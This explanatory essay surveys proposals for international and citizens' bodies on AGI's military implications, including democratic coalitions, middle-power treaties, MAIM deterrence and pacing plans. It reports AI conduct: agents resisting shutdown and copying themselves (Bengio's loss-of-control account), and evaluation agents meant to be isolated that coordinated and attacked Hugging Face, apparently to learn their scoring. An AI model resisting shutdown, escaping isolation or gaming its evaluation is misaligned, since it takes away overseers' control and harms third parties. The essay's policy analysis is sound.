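# Proposals for an international forum or citizens' convention on artificial general intelligence and its military implications

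## What is being proposed, and why it concerns the military

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Several groups want a dedicated body to deliberate on it, partly because such AI could change which states hold military power. They disagree about who should sit on that body. Some would start with allied democracies. Others prefer middle powers, meaning states with significant diplomatic or economic influence that do not lead AI development, such as Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. Still others want every member of the United Nations, expert commissioners, or ordinary citizens chosen by lot. The groups also disagree, often implicitly, about whether the body should advise, negotiate or make binding decisions.

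Most of the proposals date from 2025 and 2026, and as of December 2026 they remain calls, campaigns and essays.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring performance at least equal to that of the most competent humans on most tasks. Jerome Glenn's definition, in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the ability to edit its own code and so become steadily more intelligent. A system could meet Mitre's definition but not Glenn's, so a body with "AGI" in its mandate might spend its early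 meetings arguing about whether AGI exists yet.

One way round this is to name the abilities that matter instead of using the label "AGI". Participants at a 2025 roundtable favoured that approach, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). They wanted governments to watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

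Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would be even better at the research. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it would happen.

A forum is a recurring meeting of officials, experts or both that may issue statements but does not make law. A royal commission is a formal public inquiry in a Commonwealth country, run by appointed commissioners under written terms of reference, usually with power to compel evidence. A citizens' assembly, or citizens' convention, is a group of people chosen by lot (sortition) to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually balance the selection by age, sex, region and education. *Leaping Beyond the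 Intelligence Curse* gives the example of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20, whose 150 members met for seven long weekends.

### Five kinds of body

| Body | Members | Likely convener | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum or coalition of democracies | Allied democratic governments | A leading member state | Shared rules on AI, security and access to chips | None of its own; members act through national law |
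| Middle-power coalition | States such as Canada, the UK, Japan and Australia | One of those states | Common safety rules and a joint negotiating position | None until members legislate or sign a treaty |
| Forum open to every state | All UN members | The UN General Assembly | Resolutions, then perhaps a draft convention | Resolutions advise; a convention binds the states that ratify it |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot, from one country or many | A government, a parliament or an international body | Recommendations | Advisory, unless the convener promises to act on them |
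| Royal commission | Appointed commissioners | One Commonwealth government | A report with findings | Can usually compel evidence at home; recommendations are advisory |

These ideas have reached different stages. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued in his essays for a coalition of democracies. The middle-power idea has supporters in Ottawa, where policy specialists discussed it at the British High Commission, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has devoted an event to it, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went further in September 2026 and called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the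 world* (2026).

The most specific text at the United Nations is a letter to the president of the General Assembly. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes its request for a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention with one part on narrow AI and another on AGI. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang are among those who favour deliberation by citizens. A royal commission would need the least diplomacy, since a single government can appoint one.

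### Is there a plan for a body on military questions?

Nobody appears to have published a developed plan for a standing forum or convention devoted to AGI's military implications. The idea has no agreed membership, terms of reference or budget. Existing efforts in related areas each cover part of the subject.

The nearest thing to such a forum is the roundtable already mentioned, which two non-profit organisations, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, held at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people, including two members of Congress and specialists from national security institutions and industry, met to discuss AGI, national security and global risk. But it was a single American meeting, and only one of the six policy options that the organisers drew from it concerns coordination with allies. The other five concern the US government's own preparations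 or its dealings with AI companies.

CIGI ran a workshop on a similar subject, and its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, a time-bound think tank of experts with no mandate from states, published a paper on strategic competition in April 2026. Di Berardo (2026), in *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry*, announced a three-hour panel on almost exactly this subject, scheduled for 4 December 2026 in Bangkok. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* links a citizens' body to the arms race and counts militarisation among the threats that regulation has done little to counter.

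Governments already meet to discuss military uses of AI short of AGI. At the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles, according to InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. There are also meetings on AGI, but they do not include governments. A forum on AGI's military implications would have to bring governments together to discuss AGI itself.

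### How AGI could change the balance of power

Mitre, who directs work on global risks at the research organisation RAND, sorts the danger into five problems. The list is useful for assessing the proposed bodies, because the problems do not all require the same participants.

One concern is that AGI could give a state decisive new weapons. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. A state with such a model could search an enemy's networks for weaknesses on a scale that no human team could match. If it found enough of them, it could launch what Mitre calls a splendid first cyber strike, one so complete that the victim could not answer in kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence, by finding hidden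 submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence work. The paper calls the result a strategic monopoly, in which one state could impose its will on all the others.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks this unlikely. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In his view, an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move forces at random, disconnect systems from networks or deliver weapons by other routes. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This argument is strong, but it applies only to states that have a survivable nuclear arsenal, and most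 states have none. Japan, Canada and Australia rely on an ally's arsenal, which gives them a reason of their own to want a seat in an international forum.

National power could also shift with no single wonder weapon. Mitre points to the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology widely has usually counted for more than inventing it. AGI in general use could tip the contest between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add an economic route: if AI agents can do skilled work, then a country's stock of AI chips becomes something like a workforce. On this account the race has no finishing line, and the participants at the Capitol roundtable said much the same of China, whose policy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on frontier breakthroughs. (Frontier AI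 means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

Wider access to weapons of mass destruction is a different sort of problem because it threatens rivals alike. Mitre uses the term "malicious mentor" for a system that explains to a non-expert, step by step, how to make a dangerous pathogen or piece of malware. There is still a gap between knowing how to build a weapon and building it, but AI agents that carry out tasks could narrow it. Fearon regards this spread of destructive power, together with mass subversion, as a greater danger than war between great powers. Washington and Beijing want roughly the same thing on this issue, so a forum that excluded either would lose the subject on which agreement is easiest.

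In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US policy forum, the computer scientist Bengio explains how people could lose control of AI. An AI agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it may act to avoid shutdown unless its designers prevent this. It could copy itself to other computers, influence people, and eventually reduce its dependence on them. Military competition makes this more likely because it rewards haste. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that states in an AI race would accept risks of 10% or more rather than lose.

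The remaining problem, crisis instability, can arise even if AGI never works, as long as leaders believe a rival is about to get it. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about which is ahead. Each may then enter a confrontation expecting to win. Automated systems leave less time to reconsider, and a hidden cyber intrusion may already have disabled forces that one side is counting on. A state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail has a motive to strike early, whether or not Fearon is right about the deterrent.

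Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. An open race would probably need somewhere for rivals to exchange information, so a forum could be useful even on Kreps's view. It is less clear what that forum could agree on. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems are often identical, and inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Bengio still wants treaties, but only if the parties can verify each other's compliance.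 On the evidence available in 2024, he found no reliable way to do this and suggested building one into the chips.

Bengio's list of threats, unlike Mitre's, includes the risk that whoever controls the first superintelligence will use it at home to manipulate voters or seize power. Generals and diplomats are poorly placed to guard against that, which is perhaps the best military reason for including citizens.

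### Deterrence as a rival answer

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will negotiate an end to the AI race. They think a voluntary halt would fail because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify a treaty. They instead propose a scheme that relies on fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate.

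If a state began a project that might give it a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeded or ran out of control, so they would spy on it. If they judged it too dangerous, they would sabotage it, at first covertly by corrupting training data or degrading the training run, then by open cyberattack on cooling or power systems, and as a last resort by bombing the datacentre. Knowing this, no state would start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this deterrence already exists by default, since datacentres above ground cannot survive a missile attack and burying them would multiply construction time by three to five.

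*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that the nuclear analogy breaks down. In the nuclear case, a first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from nuclear war and I the cost of acting. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With an even chance of success the prize must exceed 102; with a 1 percent chance it must exceed 10,000. A secure arsenal thus makes patience the safe choice. In a race to AGI, by contrast, a state that waits may find itself dominated if its rival succeeds, and ruined along with everyone else if the rival loses control. Waiting no longer buys survival. The model concerns retaliation after AGI exists, however, while MAIM depends on sabotage before then. The dispute therefore comes down to whether rivals could detect a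 dangerous project and stop it in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in deterrence but expect it to slow AI development rather than permanently halt it. They also see a risk of escalation, because if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

MAIM would itself require negotiation, so it is less of an alternative to a forum than it first appears. Under the proposal, the AI powers would agree on what each step of escalation means, open datacentres to some form of inspection, and renounce fortification, much as the superpowers renounced most missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The negotiators would be the few states able to carry out the sabotage, which would exclude most middle powers and all citizens.

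### Where AI stands in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans have shortened quickly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Others are skeptical, including Newport, who says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. He may be right, but several of the problems Mitre describes could arise with much less capable AI.

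One of them became concrete in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. The agents fell well short of the independent actor in Mitre's testimony, but if they had broken into a foreign defence ministry at a time of international tension, its officials would have had to guess whether a government was behind the intrusion.

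By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development, which President Trump opposed. The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six developers, and may let the industry set up its own standards organisation, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. This arrangement is between one government and its companies, and other states have no part in it.

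### The objection that this is a distraction

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025) that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from the harm AI is doing now. O'Sullivan says it also flatters AI companies by letting them pose as humanity's guardians. One of the essay's examples of present harm is military, that of automated weapons systems targeting a Palestinian's neighbourhood. O'Sullivan adds that talk of an arms race makes matters worse because it lets governments invoke national security against democratic debate.

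Libertatea's *Inteligența artificială este mai periculoasă decât armele nucleare, susțin experții* reports that the Dutch defence chief, Onno Eichelsheim, told the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, that armed forces already use AI. He said Ukraine had used it to anticipate Russian attacks and the United States had used it to plan strikes on Iranian targets. A forum that discussed only superintelligence would not address these uses.

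Part of O'Sullivan's argument has aged badly. It relies on experts having promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, while the date kept receding. Recent forecasts have instead moved the date closer, and the Hugging Face attack has happened. O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about who sets the agenda, and the same essay supports deliberation. It recommends citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious local uses of AI, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research.

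It applies most to a body whose mandate begins only when AGI arrives. Human responsibility for the use of force, time to think in a crisis and testing before deployment matter as much for today's targeting software as for future agents. DeMarinis's *The Enormous Dangers of Military Artificial Intelligence* already treats present military AI and the approach of AGI as one subject for international regulation. A forum could also start with weapons in service, though these would be less comfortable to discuss than hypothetical ones. At A Coruña, some delegations were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was not binding, according to Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process.

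## The case for a forum of democracies

The case for starting with allies rests on four premises. Most of the leading AI companies and their chip suppliers are in democracies. Allied governments can share secrets and trust each other's inspections in a way that rivals cannot. An autocracy with a military lead in AI would be dangerous. And states that hold the best chips and models can negotiate from strength. On this view, democracies should agree among themselves before bargaining with China. The result might resemble the Halifax International Security Forum, where officials and experts from democracies meet every year, except that its members could also share or withhold chips and models.

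### An alliance built on chips

Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of a forum of democracies. After the Paris summit in February 2025, his company, Anthropic, urged democracies to keep the lead in AI. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out a programme for doing so.

The argument starts from military power. If AI soon amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, a government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. Amodei thinks that a state whose AI was three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

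Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules. In the version he proposes for the United States, independent experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. If allies adopted compatible rules, a company would not face a different test in every country.

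The military commitments go further than those of most forums. To defend one another with AI, members would together make enough drones and cyberdefences, build classified computing capacity and share intelligence. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home, but would otherwise keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other states as they met its standards, ideally until it included every country.

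This proposal is closer to an alliance than to a forum. Amodei does not name the members, explain how they would vote, or say who would judge whether an applicant met the standards. A government that liked the idea would have to call a meeting to settle those questions, so the alliance would probably begin as a forum.

### How far the premises hold

Most frontier AI companies are in democracies, but nearly all of those are in the United States. The chip industry is more dispersed. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, besides Taiwan, as essential to the supply chain. That gives the allies something to bargain with and Washington a reason to consult them, because an export ban fails if one important supplier keeps selling.

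The lead is also hard to protect. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger action against chip smuggling, remote access to overseas datacentres, model theft, and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A coalition could help with some of this, since overseas datacentres fall under other governments' jurisdiction. It could do much less about distillation, which requires only access to a product that companies are trying to sell.

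Trust between allies is patchy. The Five Eyes (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have long-standing arrangements for sharing intelligence, which is why Forethought puts them at the centre of its project, but the four chip-supplying states are outside that group. Even Forethought, which is sympathetic to cooperation, does not assume that allies will trust each other. It lists weaker information security as a drawback of adding countries, and its design includes safeguards against the United States taking the project for itself. Letting foreign inspectors into a country's most valuable company also requires more trust than sharing intelligence about a third country.

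Nuclear-armed states would face limited danger from an autocracy with a lead in AI, according to James Fearon's argument about nuclear arsenals, but their neighbours would be more exposed. Amodei also worries that AI could make repression much harder to overthrow, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and an automated drone army might not. This risk exists in democracies too, as he accepts. His June essay recommends banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and subjecting such weapons to oversight by courts or legislatures, perhaps through an off switch. I think most readers would agree that the premise is sound only if the coalition also restrains its own members.

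The argument for negotiating from strength is weakest on timing. The Indian Express reports that Amodei hopes widening the American lead over the next three to five years will leave more room to negotiate limits later. But in June he expected extremely powerful AI if existing trends continued for only another year or two. If that forecast is right, the most dangerous systems will arrive before the United States has the bargaining position he hopes for. Slowing AI development would help, but he estimates that it might delay these systems by a year or two.

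### Three steps for slowing down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development, which they called pacing. In July they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose website lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a slightly higher count. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to coordinate a slowdown.

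The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a modest request, because they asked for the ability to slow down and left open whether anyone should use it. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to strap a rocket engine to the car. The signatories did not say which countries should take part, so either a coalition of democracies or a body that included China could meet their request.

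On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress now. He argued that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A slowdown in 2023 would, in his view, have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He considered current models worth studying and thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

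Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same access as employees. They would check how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. Governments would have little to do at first, though he wants them to make the step compulsory for other companies. Allies would benefit only if they could see what the evaluators found, and a forum would be a sensible place to negotiate that access.

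In the next step, democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests how a limit could work. For example, once a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Governments would have to mediate the agreements or relax competition law.

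In September, Amodei described this step as mainly an arrangement among companies. Nearly all of those companies are American, so allied governments would have had little to do. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) of democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, which leaves more room for a forum of states.

Global coordination, the last step, requires the United States and its allies to negotiate with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify compliance. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on AI improving itself might follow. Part 2 adds that the United States should maintain its export controls while it talks to China, and endorses a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

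### The obstacle in competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But some are illegal regardless of their benefits, including price-fixing and agreements among competitors simply to restrict output. As Holland & Knight explain, a pact to develop AI more slowly could fall into that category, and a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. Companies that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than companies that fund safety research jointly and each set their own timetable. A statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

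Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, on the legal site Lawfare, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

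They have a point about evaluators, because a company can admit them without consulting its competitors. A shared limit on the pace of development is harder to arrange. The cleanest solution would be a law imposing the same limit on everyone, since companies that obey a law are not making a pact. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage from the September essay in which Amodei also regards regulating all American frontier companies as the most effective method. An American law or waiver would not resolve the issue in other countries, so if frontier companies emerged elsewhere in the coalition, its members would also have to coordinate their competition rules.

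### Building AGI together

Forethought proposes a much more ambitious project, in which allied states would build AGI jointly and ban frontier training outside the project. The model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium of the 1960s. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It describes the design as a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and says its author does not plan to pursue it.

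The nine founders would be the Five Eyes plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan could join later, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

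Votes would follow investment:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States would control them. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include what values to train into the system, whether to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

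That restraint is weaker than it appears because Forethought gives companies no votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67 percent, barely enough for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, and could meet the two-thirds test alone. Unless the treaty fixed the US vote at 52 percent, the only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree.

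Forethought adds physical safeguards to stop Washington from seizing the project's datacentres once AGI exists. Half of the datacentres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to consent before anyone could use them. However, giving nine governments access to the kill switches would also give an enemy nine possible routes to them.

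Forethought expects the joint project to have a lower risk of leading to an AI-enabled dictatorship, more legitimacy and more widely shared benefits than a purely American one. Pooled resources might also produce a larger lead, which would make it easier to pause at a dangerous moment and reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But a committee of states could be slow enough to fall behind a competitor, or incompetent enough to lose control of the AI. With more participants, secrets could also leak from more places.

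To persuade Washington to accept, its partners could offer money, talent and a guaranteed supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or even to sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe AGI is close. It also suggests that the other democracies form their own group before approaching the United States, since they would bargain better together.

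### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that he meant to keep it ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. A day later he called the concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked and should stop pretending to need permission.

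The administration was not entirely hostile. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, called Amodei's moves "pretty sensible" in The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

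The accord covers some of what Amodei wanted from evaluators, but it sets no limit on the pace of development, and no other government signed it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the ceremony that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. He accepts Amodei's view that America must stay ahead but rejects the idea of using the lead to slow down. This administration might welcome a coalition to deny chips to China, but not one that limited how fast American companies develop AI. Without the United States, a coalition of democracies would have few frontier companies to limit.

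Supporters can reply that opinions have been changing fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, yet after the Hugging Face attack he said the industry might have to pace itself. Another incident could change minds in Washington too, which is a good reason to have a plan ready. Forethought gives much the same reason for publishing its own.

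### The chief advocate's interests

Amodei runs a company that would have to live under these rules, and its competitors would too. Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. It wants the government to impose on others the testing it already does. And Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. (Altman said later that month that OpenAI would delay its own until it could make confident safety decisions, according to Basu.)

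Karpf's best point is that the evaluators may lack influence and independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are paid well by an AI company's investors may come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, while those who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which makes the question of independence more pressing.

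Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). His record partly supports him. The June essay proposes letting the government block a company's product, so Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The criticism of evaluators still applies wherever they have no legal backing.

Karpf does not mention that denying chips to China would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A coalition could still be a good idea, because a self-interested proposal can be right. But the self-interest suggests that governments should write the forum's agenda themselves, hear from AI companies as witnesses, and have the evaluators report to someone the companies do not pay.

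### Who counts as a democracy?

Amodei's test for membership depends more on how governments behave than on whether they hold elections. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. These include the ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons and an end to agencies buying Americans' personal data and analysing it in bulk. He says current law still permits that practice, so the United States, which the coalition could not do without, would not yet meet its standards. The founders could admit it anyway, which would make the test hard to enforce on other countries, or let members join by promising to adopt the safeguards by a deadline.

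Forethought avoids the problem by choosing founding countries for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry. This leaves out most of the world's democracies, including India and France, and Forethought concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people. It defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, doubts that any single coalition of democracies can govern risks on this scale.

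Even close allies disagree about what AI should be free to do. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that an international regime could import foreign speech restrictions that the US Constitution would forbid. This could be a serious problem for a body that regulated what chatbots say. A forum that dealt only with weapons, security and loss of control could mostly avoid it, which is an argument for a narrow mandate.

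### Would it speed up the race?

A coalition that arms its members and withholds chips from everyone else gives the excluded states a reason to build their own. The Decoder described Amodei's June essay as Cold War logic, and Chinese commentary used a similar phrase about his call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's criticism in *On The Adolescence of Technology* is telling because he supports export controls. He thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

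The joint project carries the greater risk. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. It would accept an earlier date in return for more control over the final stages, but a rival government might see only the larger training runs. Under the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, other states would try to sabotage an allied project that planned to monopolize AGI. The promise of benefits for countries in good standing would have to be very credible to dissuade them.

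Defenders of the coalition would say that the race is already under way, mostly between American companies, and that common rules would at least slow those companies down. A developer needs a lead of more than a few weeks before it can stop and test. This is plausible, but it depends on the leader using its advantage to be cautious, and Trump has said he wants to keep the lead. Allies could ask for a commitment in advance, for example that members will delay a dangerous model for a stated number of months whenever their lead is long enough. Amodei's June essay contains no such commitment, and a forum of democracies could usefully begin by negotiating one.

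## The case for middle powers meeting first

Advocates of a middle-power coalition argue that if Washington will not slow its companies down, other governments should begin talks without it rather than wait for it to change its mind. The United States and China are both trying to win the AI race, so neither has much reason to call the first meeting. Canada, Britain, Japan and Australia would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they have little say in how American and Chinese companies train their models.

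Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at CIGI, made this case at the event *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*. According to the event's announcement, most informed estimates put AI that could threaten human extinction two to ten years away. Canada has no direct influence over the companies likely to build it, but could help lead an effort to prevent the worst outcomes. BetaKit reports that one advocate at the Ottawa meeting said staff at American AI companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not consider their own government a reliable, good-faith actor. The claim is second-hand and the advocate is unnamed, so it deserves only modest weight.

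The coalition could have a treaty ready for the superpowers to sign later, which is much more achievable than forcing either of them to stop now. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in January 2026 that Canada should prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign "when the crisis hits". He reasoned that uncontrollable AI would defeat Donald Trump and Xi Jinping alike, so both would eventually have to cooperate.

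### CIGI's draft convention

CIGI has already sketched such a text in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a treaty in two stages. States would first sign a framework convention with a broad objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity), some principles, and a Conference of the Parties where signatories would meet. They could agree on this quickly because it would commit them to little. They would then negotiate separate protocols on particular subjects and sign them one at a time.

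The paper lists nine possible protocols. They range from sharing AI's economic gains to preventing concentrations of power, and one concerns military uses of AI. But it works out only one in any detail, on public safety, which would cover AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues put that first because the harm could be enormous and could come soon, and because even rivals want to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

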